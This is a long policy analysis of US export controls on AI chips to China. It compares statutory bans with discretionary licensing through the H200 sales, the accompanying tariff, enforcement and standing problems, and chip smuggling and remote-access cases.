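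For nearly four decades hardly anyone pressed for repeal, because American production was falling and imports were rising, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Exports and Related Provisions in P.L. 114-113*. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, and output rose from 5.6 million barrels a day in 2011 to 8.7 million in 2014, according to Reed Smith's *US Government Repeals Crude Oil Export Ban* (2015). American crude at times sold for as much as $30 a barrel less than foreign oil. At that gap, a company producing 100,000 barrels a day earned $3 million a day less than it would have at foreign prices.

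The definition of crude oil began to matter once companies could make money by exporting products that fell outside it. Officials had generally not read the ban to cover refined products, and exports of them thrived, as Pillsbury's *US Repeals Longstanding Ban on Export of Crude Oil* notes. A refiner could buy cheap crude in Texas and sell petrol abroad at world prices. In 2014 BIS went further and told two companies that a very light oil counted as a refined product after minimal processing. Exemptions also allowed some exports of crude itself. By 2015 about 500,000 barrels of crude a day were leaving legally, nearly all for Canada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Crude Oil Exports to International Destinations*.

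Congress repealed the ban on 18 December 2015 as part of a large spending law, in a deal that also extended tax credits for wind and solar power. The new provision, in the U.S. Code's *Oil exports, safety valve, and maritime security*, forbids officials to restrict crude exports, with a few exceptions. One exception, in the U.S. Code (2020), lets the President declare a national emergency and impose restrictions for up to a year.

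Congress repealed the oil export ban about five years after production began to climb, compared with the 14 years it took for satellites. But the oil ban, unlike the chip bills, applied to every destination, and it cost producers in many states money.

### Fighter aircraft and mercury

Congress avoided technical definitions when it blocked exports of the F-22, the Air Force's stealth fighter. In 1997 Representative David Obey of Wisconsin had a sentence added to the annual defense spending law that forbade using the law's funds to approve or license a sale of the F-22 to any foreign government. Officials cannot approve a sale without spending money, if only on their own salaries, so the clause worked as a ban. It had no waiver and applied even to close allies.

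A funding ban of this kind expires with the spending law, so Congress has had to renew it each year. Opponents have had regular chances to remove it but have not succeeded. Japan badly wanted the F-22, but Congress went only as far as letting the Defense Department study an export version, in the law for fiscal 2010. By then the U.S. government had decided to stop buying F-22s. Japan chose the F-35 in December 2011, and the Air Force received its last F-22 the next year.

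The clause named one aircraft, so its scope was clear. It therefore did not cover the F-35, a newer stealth fighter that the United States developed with allies and sells to many of them. A law that banned exports of the "B200" by name would be just as clear, but Nvidia could still seek a licence to export its next model.

The Mercury Export Ban Act of 2008 has directly prohibited exports of elemental mercury since 1 January 2013, with a narrow exemption for essential uses. Its purpose was to keep the toxic metal out of small gold mines abroad. Congress later had to broaden the ban, even though an element does not become obsolete. Traders could export mercury compounds and have the metal recovered overseas, so in 2016 Congress added five compounds to the ban, with effect from 2020.

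### A fixed number, an adjustable number or a date

Chip rules already combine two of these designs, numerical limits and a date test. Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews exports of a chip to China case by case if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). BIS can change its own limits. After it did so in October 2023, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported that the press expected updates at least once a year.

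A hypothetical example shows how differently the designs work over time. If the best chip on sale in January 2026 had a TPP of 36,000, as the B200 does, and the best score doubled every two years, it would reach 288,000 by January 2032.

| Rule adopted in January 2026 | Fastest chip allowed in 2032 | Share of the best chip's TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed limit of 21,000 | 21,000 | 7 per cent |
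| A limit that officials raise in step with the best chip | 168,000 | 58 per cent |
| A ban on every chip first sold after January 2026 | 36,000 | 13 per cent |

The fixed number starts at 58 per cent of the best chip and becomes stricter every year without any new decision. That may be welcome if the aim is to widen the American lead. But the 2,000 MTOPS threshold shows how soon such a number can cover ordinary products, and if foreign companies also sell the restricted goods, the main effect is that American sellers lose customers.

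A date test removes the incentive to design a chip that falls just under a performance limit. On its own, it would have allowed exports of the B200, so drafters combine it with performance limits. A date test also favours old chips over slower new ones that use less electricity.

Only an adjustable threshold can keep the permitted chips at a steady distance behind the best ones. Congress could not do this by writing a schedule of increases into the law. The computer threshold rose 95-fold in the four years to 2002 but then took 17 years to rise another 93-fold in its new unit, and no schedule drawn up in 1997 would have fitted both periods.

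A President who dislikes an adjustable limit can raise it until it no longer matters, as happened to the computer notices in 2001. Congress could make this harder by tying each increase to a fact that outsiders can check. Bush's officials justified the 190,000 MTOPS threshold with a forecast of what companies were about to sell. A chip law could instead keep the old threshold in force until officials proved that a foreign company was already selling chips of the new speed in large numbers.

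## How discretionary licensing of AI chips has worked since 2022

BIS has set an adjustable limit on AI chip exports since October 2022, and no statute specifies when it should tighten or loosen that limit. Under President Biden, it tightened the rules repeatedly. Under President Trump, it has both tightened and loosened them, and it reversed its decision on one chip after about three months.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

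The October 2022 rule covered the A100 and the H100, Nvidia's best chips at the time. Nvidia then sold versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, in China. The H800 was still good enough for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to use for its language model, as the Congressional Research Service notes. BIS took a year to restrict these versions. A month later, in November 2023, Nvidia announced three more chips for China, including the H20, which BIS did not restrict until April 2025.

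In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. A Chinese company then needed a licence to buy the memory by itself but, because of the delay, could still buy it inside an H20 without one.

AMD also designed processors that fell just below the limits, and ChangXin Memory, a Chinese manufacturer, reportedly recalculated its chips' features to escape the 2022 controls. BIS can take months to write a new control, and buyers who expect it can stockpile chips in the meantime. Conditions that China's antitrust regulator set in 2020 may make stockpiling easier, because they require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

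Congress would probably have been even slower. If it had written the October 2022 limits into law and given nobody the power to change them, the A800 and H800 would have stayed legal to export until Congress passed another law.

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025). The company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

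In July the administration said it would allow the sales after all. Officials began reviewing applications late that month and soon approved some, but Nvidia told investors on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had shipped nothing under those approvals by 27 August.

The H20 was as useful in a supercomputer in July as it had been in April, but the United States and China were in trade talks. That month BIS dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, and it reportedly held back other controls during the talks. Khawam sees this as a break with the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable.

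Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks the government more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and press for something better.

### The decision to sell the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20, measured by total processing performance (TPP).

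The administration gave commercial and strategic reasons for the policy. Trump said it would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controls should change with the technology. Sacks, the White House adviser, thought that strict controls had given market share to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, and that Washington would keep some leverage over Chinese AI if it ran on American chips.

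Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, concluded that no policy allowing these sales could both be enforceable and protect national security. He favors banning all AI chip exports to China.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS put the new policy into effect on 15 January, 38 days after Trump's announcement. It did not have to seek public comment first because ECRA exempts its rules from that requirement.

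The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves a chip to case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800, and AMD's MI325X, with 6,000, both qualify. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), thought BIS had tailored the rule to those two products. In its summary of the rule, BIS requires a chip to have already been on sale, but the amended regulation omits this condition, so Nvidia could argue that a later chip within the limits also qualifies.

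The policy applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. A shipment directly from Taiwan to a company in Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, as does a shipment to that company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS is therefore more willing to license H200s for a Chinese company's data centre in China than for the same company's data centre abroad.

Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory may test a sample of its own choosing. It cannot have a financial interest in anyone involved in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

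The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. If officials read the capacity condition strictly, few sales could meet it while American buyers are short of chips, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell by closely related processes.

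BIS also capped the volume:

maximum TPP exported to China and Macau = 0.5 × TPP of the same chip shipped to American customers since its launch

Suppose that Nvidia has sold 1 million H200s for use in the United States. The cap is

0.5 × 1,000,000 × 15,832 = 7.9 billion

which is enough for 500,000 H200s. For a single unchanged model, the result is the same as counting chips. A model that has sold in America for years starts with a large allowance, and each further American sale adds to it. But a chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. Nvidia could not have used this route for another H20.

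The remaining conditions concern the customer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, and that nobody on the Entity List will get remote access to them. It must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the seller must list the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. Such a buyer may not give model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to a user it has not disclosed unless BIS agrees.

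BIS says it will routinely check these certifications. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, predicted "significant verification challenges", because a buyer can move the chips once they are inside China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions and told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" them.

### From a 15 per cent share to a 25 per cent tariff

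In August 2025 the government approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 on the understanding that it would receive 15 per cent of the proceeds, the first time it had asked for a share. Fortune (2025) reported that Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, described this as an "expectation" that officials had not put into any regulation. Nvidia warned investors that such a request might expose it to lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies.

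For the H200, Trump raised the share to 25 per cent, and this time the government gave it a legal form. On 14 January 2026 he signed the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow class of AI chips. Importers pay the tariff when H200s bound for China stop in the United States for testing.

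Two provisions of ordinary customs law would have kept the government from collecting most of this money. A company that imports goods and then exports them can usually reclaim nearly all of the duty through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. Goods can also be held in a foreign trade zone, which counts as outside American customs territory, and leave again without duty. The BIS rule prevents that by requiring the tests to take place inside the customs territory. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that the testing is widely understood to be mainly a way to collect the money.

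ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Opponents of the tariff can argue that it is in effect such a fee. The tariff took effect on the same day as the BIS rule and covers much the same chips, which enter the country only because BIS requires the tests. The Secretary of Commerce did report that chip imports threatened national security, but only on 22 December, two weeks after Trump announced the H200 deal.

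The government can reply that the tariff applies to the chips, not to the licence application. A company would owe nothing if it got a licence but shipped no chips, or if it made its chips in America. ECRA's wording gives this reply some support, because its ban on fees covers the handling of an application, and the tariff falls due only after BIS has approved one. But on that reading BIS could openly sell licences as long as it charged for them after approval, which Congress can hardly have intended.

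The courts may never decide whether the arrangement violates ECRA or the Export Clause. A chipmaker that won a case on either ground might lose its licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued over the arrangement in January 2026, but they asked a Delaware court only for access to company records.

### What BIS approved

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Mast used a power in ECRA to publish the records for AI chips going to China, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to export 3.4 million chips. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or 26 per cent. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists the main recipients:

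| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, including a subsidiary | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |

The search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD got about 47,000 between them, judging by the totals in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

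The figure of 75,000 recurs so often that BIS probably had an unpublished ceiling for each seller and customer, although no such ceiling appears in the January rule. Sellers had asked to send Alibaba about 950,000 chips. Requests for Tencent, Baidu and BYD were approved in full, perhaps because the sellers knew how many chips to ask for. The approvals totalled almost exactly what outside analysts had expected the 50 per cent cap to allow, which Khawam gives as nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents.

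Members of Congress objected most to the buyers. The Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, well before BIS approved chip sales to the company. The case of Alibaba, Baidu and BYD is less clear, because the Pentagon added them in February 2026, withdrew the list soon afterwards and restored them only in June. The January rule excludes military users as BIS defines them and does not refer to the Pentagon's list, so officials could approve Tencent without breaking it.

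Mast's committee also said Nvidia had asked to use intermediaries that might be smuggling fronts. A New York Times investigation, which Lau and colleagues summarise, found that some approved buyers and server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

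The records give the status of all these orders as "not shipped".

### Beijing's limits and Nvidia's halt

US conditions caused some of the delay, but the Chinese government was the greater obstacle. After Trump's December announcement, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told technology companies to pause their orders. They later gave conditional approvals, reportedly requiring the companies to buy Chinese chips as well.

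By July 2026 Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, according to press reports in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models. Total purchases might come to fewer than 200,000 H200s, less than a quarter of the number BIS had already approved.

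Shipments began that summer. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff brought in about $600 million.

Two people familiar with the matter said that another 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at $30,000 each the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's licensed sales to China. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold.

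Chinese companies wanted the hardware. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Four years after the A800, Chinese companies were still committing far more money to chips that fit under the limits than to licensed ones.

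On 17 November Kress, the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned five days earlier over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Dilin Wu, an analyst quoted in CBS News's *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, thought the company wanted to reassure regulators. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

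### Discretion and one administration's choices

BIS has worked under the same statute in both administrations, so comparing them helps show which results come from discretion itself. Under both, manufacturers designed chips to fit beneath the limits, and BIS took a year or more to respond. This is a weakness of numerical limits, and a statute would share it unless it included a rule like the AI OVERWATCH Act's test for newly marketed chips. The confidentiality of licensing also predates Trump. Reporters had named some approved buyers earlier, but the records became public only because a committee chairman chose to release them.

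Only the Trump administration approved sales of the H200 to China and took a share of the proceeds. China had lobbied the Biden administration hard for better chips, and Biden's officials could legally have agreed, but they kept tightening the controls. The Trump administration also turned down Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. Someone who objects to the H200 sales could reasonably blame the President's judgment rather than the licensing system.

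But these choices depended on officials' discretion to grant or refuse licences. China can trade magnets for a licence only if an official can grant one. Chipmakers accept a 25 per cent charge because officials could otherwise refuse the sale. The government could make neither bargain if the law required it to deny licences, or if exporters did not need them.

There is little evidence on whether the January safeguards work, because the certifications covered actual deliveries for about six months at most and Beijing let in few chips. If China had let in all 879,868, BIS would have had to check what Tencent and ByteDance were doing with several hundred thousand of them.

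Discretion also weakens the administration's case for selling. Sacks's argument depends on Chinese companies coming to rely on American chips. But those companies watched BIS block the H20 "indefinitely" in April 2025 and release it in July, and they know that a later President could restore the presumption of denial for the H200 within weeks. Because they might lose their supplier so quickly, they have good reason to keep paying Huawei to improve its chips.

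## Enforcing a ban against officials, smugglers and remote users

Suppose the chip ban is law and BIS licenses the 10,000 Blackwells for Shanghai anyway. Under the *Youngstown* test, the President would have almost no authority to order this. But a judge could stop the sale only if somebody brought a case that the court was allowed to hear, and export law makes that very difficult.

### Who could take BIS to court

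People who challenge a federal agency's decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside decisions that are unlawful or unreasonable. They cannot do so for most export decisions, because the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts officials' actions under the main part of ECRA from the procedure act's provisions on judicial review, public comment and hearings. The chief exception is for penalties, which BIS can impose only after offering a hearing. The chip bills would put their bans in the same part of ECRA, so the exemption would cover them unless Congress wrote otherwise.

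The export statute that preceded ECRA had an equivalent exemption. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, called it unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it. The conference accepted that export control is sensitive, and wanted judicial review to burden foreign policy as little as possible. Congress kept the exemption when it passed ECRA in 2018.

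Judges can still hear constitutional claims and *ultra vires* claims, which allege that officials acted entirely outside their powers. *Ultra vires* claims rarely succeed. In 2020 BIS put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company argued that ECRA did not allow a listing on that ground, but in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was unlikely to win. The Supreme Court stressed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that an *ultra vires* claim requires an action "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute.

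A command to "deny all licenses" for restricted chips is about as specific as a prohibition can be, so someone challenging a Blackwell licence would have a much better argument than Changji Esquel had. Finding a plaintiff with standing would be harder, because that person must have a concrete injury that the licence caused and that a court can remedy.

Nvidia would not sue over a licence it had asked for. AMD might have standing if BIS licensed Nvidia's chips and refused AMD's, because courts often let a company challenge a decision that frees its competitor from regulation. But AMD would more likely apply for its own licence. An American cloud company waiting for Blackwell chips could say that the sale had delayed its order, but it would have to show that those particular chips would otherwise have come to it. Courts reject suits by citizens who merely fear China's army, because they have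 no better claim than anyone else in the country.

Members of Congress would also have trouble establishing standing to sue. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court held that individual legislators could not sue merely because a law had weakened their institution. A whole chamber may have a stronger claim. In 2020 an appeals court let the House sue over money that President Trump had spent on a border wall without its approval, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the dispute had ended. Congress could include a right to sue in the chip ban, perhaps for American chip buyers, but each plaintiff would still have to prove a real injury.

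### When officials decline to punish

Officials could also leave the ban in place and not punish companies that break it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, because the agency had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide where to spend its limited staff and money, and that it coerces nobody when it does nothing.

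A plaintiff can overcome the presumption if Congress has given the agency enforcement instructions that a court can apply. The Court left open whether the presumption would hold if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it abandoned its statutory duties. A public promise to ignore all Blackwell exports might be such a policy. But *Heckler* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, from which ECRA is exempt, and a plaintiff would again need standing. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants.

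The main chip bills do not order anyone to investigate or prosecute. BIS would violate a clear duty if it licensed the 10,000 Blackwells, but it would probably not violate any duty by failing to pursue a smuggler who shipped the same chips.

BIS has already declined to enforce some of its own chip rules. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that the non-enforcement policy did not cover chips for companies with Chinese parents, because that licence requirement was older than the rule. For a year and a half, then, exporters had to consult agency announcements to learn which published rules BIS was enforcing. BIS could have repealed the Diffusion Rule at any time, but it would have no power to repeal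 a statute.

### The TikTok law

The law requiring the sale of TikTok shows how far a President can go in setting aside a ban that Congress has enacted. Congress passed it in April 2024. Unless the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025, American companies could no longer distribute it in their app stores or host its data. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each American user. With 170 million users, a company could in theory owe

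$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law without dissent on 17 January 2025. Trump took office three days later and ordered the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the President certified progress towards a sale. Trump did not use it and instead kept extending his own order until a group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business in January 2026.

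Even after the order, Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February 2025, by which time Attorney General Pam Bondi had assured them in writing that they would not be liable. In her letters, which became public that July, she went beyond promising not to sue. She wrote that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the President's duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" the government's claims against the companies.

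The legal basis for that assurance is weak. An Attorney General can settle a claim, but forgiving violations in advance comes close to suspending the statute. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the President's duty to carry out the laws includes a power to forbid their execution. The plaintiffs were contractors whom Congress had ordered the government to pay, so they had an obvious right to sue. Nobody had a comparable right to have Apple fined, and since the government never sought a penalty, no court had to decide whether Bondi's letters were valid.

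### What a chip exporter would risk

A President could send Nvidia a similar letter about Blackwells, and Nvidia would have similar reasons to hesitate. A letter does not repeal a ban. The government generally has five years to bring an export case, so it could act on a shipment made in June 2027 until June 2032, more than three years after Trump's term ends. ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations and civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. If a Blackwell cost $40,000, the maximum civil penalty for 10,000 of them would be

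2 × 10,000 × $40,000 = $800 million

That is far smaller than the theoretical TikTok fines, but the threat of prison makes it more serious for the executives who sign the papers. The President could pardon them for past shipments but not for future ones.

The chip exporter would also need more help than Apple, which only had to leave an app in its store. Nvidia would need a factory, freight companies, insurers and banks to help it move goods across borders. BIS's regulations forbid anyone to finance or transport an item knowing that its export is illegal, so each of those companies would want its own assurance.

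The exporter would be better off in one respect, though. The TikTok law prohibited conduct by private companies, whereas a mandatory denial binds officials. If BIS unlawfully issued a licence, Nvidia could argue that it had shipped with permission and committed no crime, and that due process protects people who reasonably rely on what officials tell them.

A later administration would reply that the licence was void from the start, and that any chipmaker's lawyers would have understood "shall deny". The 2022 ruling against cruise lines that had relied on Treasury licences for Cuba partly supports this argument. Congress could remove most of the doubt by stating in the statute that a licence issued in breach of the ban is void and is no defence to a penalty. It could also forbid the exports directly, as the TikTok law forbade hosting the app.

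Trump has said that he wants to keep Blackwell chips from China, so slow or half-hearted enforcement of the ban is probably a more likely danger than an open refusal to enforce it. Weak enforcement would also be much harder to detect, and Congress would have to find out about it before it could respond.

### What Congress can do without a court

ECRA gives some members of Congress the right to see what BIS is doing. Under the U.S. Code (2019), officials must hand over licence applications and related records if the chair or the senior minority member of a responsible committee asks. Republicans will therefore keep this access after they lose their majorities in January 2027. Confidential records may be published only if the full committee decides that withholding them is against the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said the chip records were released in November under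 its chairman's authority and mentioned no committee vote, so a company that objected could question whether he had followed the procedure.

The President must also notify two committees before any change to the export regulations, and explain the reasons. If BIS tried to redefine "restricted chip", those committees would learn of it before the rule took effect, but they could not veto it.

Hearings can reveal information that licence files omit. On 2 December four members of Congress privately questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. According to the committee's summary, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), Commerce had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for the H200 sales early in the year. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and Teter then presented their position on a call with American officials.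 It is unclear whether Commerce changed anything as a result. On 1 December Jensen Huang had conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, as The Business Times reported, but he maintained that the company had never knowingly sold to anyone it expected to divert them.

Congress can also cut off money. A clause like the one on the F-22 could forbid BIS to spend money on licensing a restricted chip. An official who knowingly broke it would risk prosecution under the Antideficiency Act, which makes unauthorised spending a crime, but the same administration's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. Funding enforcement works better than withholding money. Congress can pay for more investigators, although it can't make them choose a particular case.

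Senators can delay the confirmation of Commerce officials until the department answers their questions. Such a hold only takes up the majority's floor time, and since 2025 the Senate has been able to confirm many lower-ranking nominees in a single vote. The threat will be greater once Democrats control the Senate, because they can refuse to confirm the next head of BIS.

### How many chips smugglers move

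None of these tools stops a seller who never applies for a licence. A statutory ban might even make smuggling more profitable if it ended legal sales of the H200.

Estimates of chip smuggling vary enormously. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is about a sixth of the number that BIS approved for legal sale between December 2025 and May 2026. Licensing policy could therefore affect how many chips China gets more than smuggling does, but smugglers also supply Blackwells, which no Chinese company can get legally.

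Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that by mid-November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office, over chips it valued in the billions of dollars. In one of the earlier cases, a Texas company and its owner admitted to smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors announced the pleas on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

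The largest case dates from March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a buyer in South-East Asia. The buyer had ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors alleged that the group set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors. More recently, officials arrested a Californian accused of smuggling over $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

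These cases show that chips are smuggled on a large scale, but not what share of the smuggling investigators catch. Legally exported chips may also reach unintended buyers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that a Chinese university with close ties to the army had bought H200s the month before, despite being on an American blacklist.

### Megaspeed

The case that set off November's scandal is still under investigation. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Press reports in October 2025 alleged that about $2 billion worth had gone on to China, which would be about 67,000 chips at $30,000 each. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not announced any charges as of early December 2026.

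Commerce began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, the executive whom some American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. But BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the visit. It listed six other companies in the region on the same day.

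The listing did not require a conviction. BIS based it on a risk of diversion, according to Business Standard's *Explained*, and that risk had been apparent for some time. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The department could answer that a public listing may warn suspects and spoil a criminal inquiry. That would explain some delay, but it is a weaker explanation for why the listing came within weeks of a scandal.

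Nvidia's role in the investigation is also in dispute. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents had pursued the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. According to the committee's summary of Teter's testimony, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Teter permission to speak to the enforcement staff. The staff told Teter that sharing information about an open investigation would be "highly unusual".

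Accounts of the shipments also conflict. An Nvidia spokesman said the company stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, according to the Hindustan Times article *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months, and Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission.

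Mandatory denial would not have stopped any of this, because BIS would have received no licence application to deny. Until November 2026, a seller generally needed no licence to send AI chips to Singapore or Malaysia unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company or the seller knew that the chips would go on to China.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer that can rent advanced chips overseas does not need to smuggle them. In October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not state whether chips in a Malaysian data centre were "for" a customer in Shanghai who only used them over the internet. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips. Cantwell's letter cited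 reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas.

BIS acted on this in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. With an H200 at 15,832 and a B200 at 36,000, that allows

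12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757 H200s

or 333 B200s. If a Malaysian data centre rented 1,000 B200s to the Shanghai company, it would be at three times the limit.

The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a training job between two linked buildings. But a customer could apparently rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence. The customer would have 3,000 chips, though not in a form suited to training one very large model. The limit therefore restricts training more than running finished models, which a company can spread over many sites. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

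The rule covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting its existing B200s to Chinese customers above the limit, it needs permission for the change of use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

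BIS also imposed a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excluded American-owned companies that meet reporting rules. This may be the more useful change against smuggling, because BIS would now receive an application before a company like Megaspeed got its chips, and could look into the buyer.

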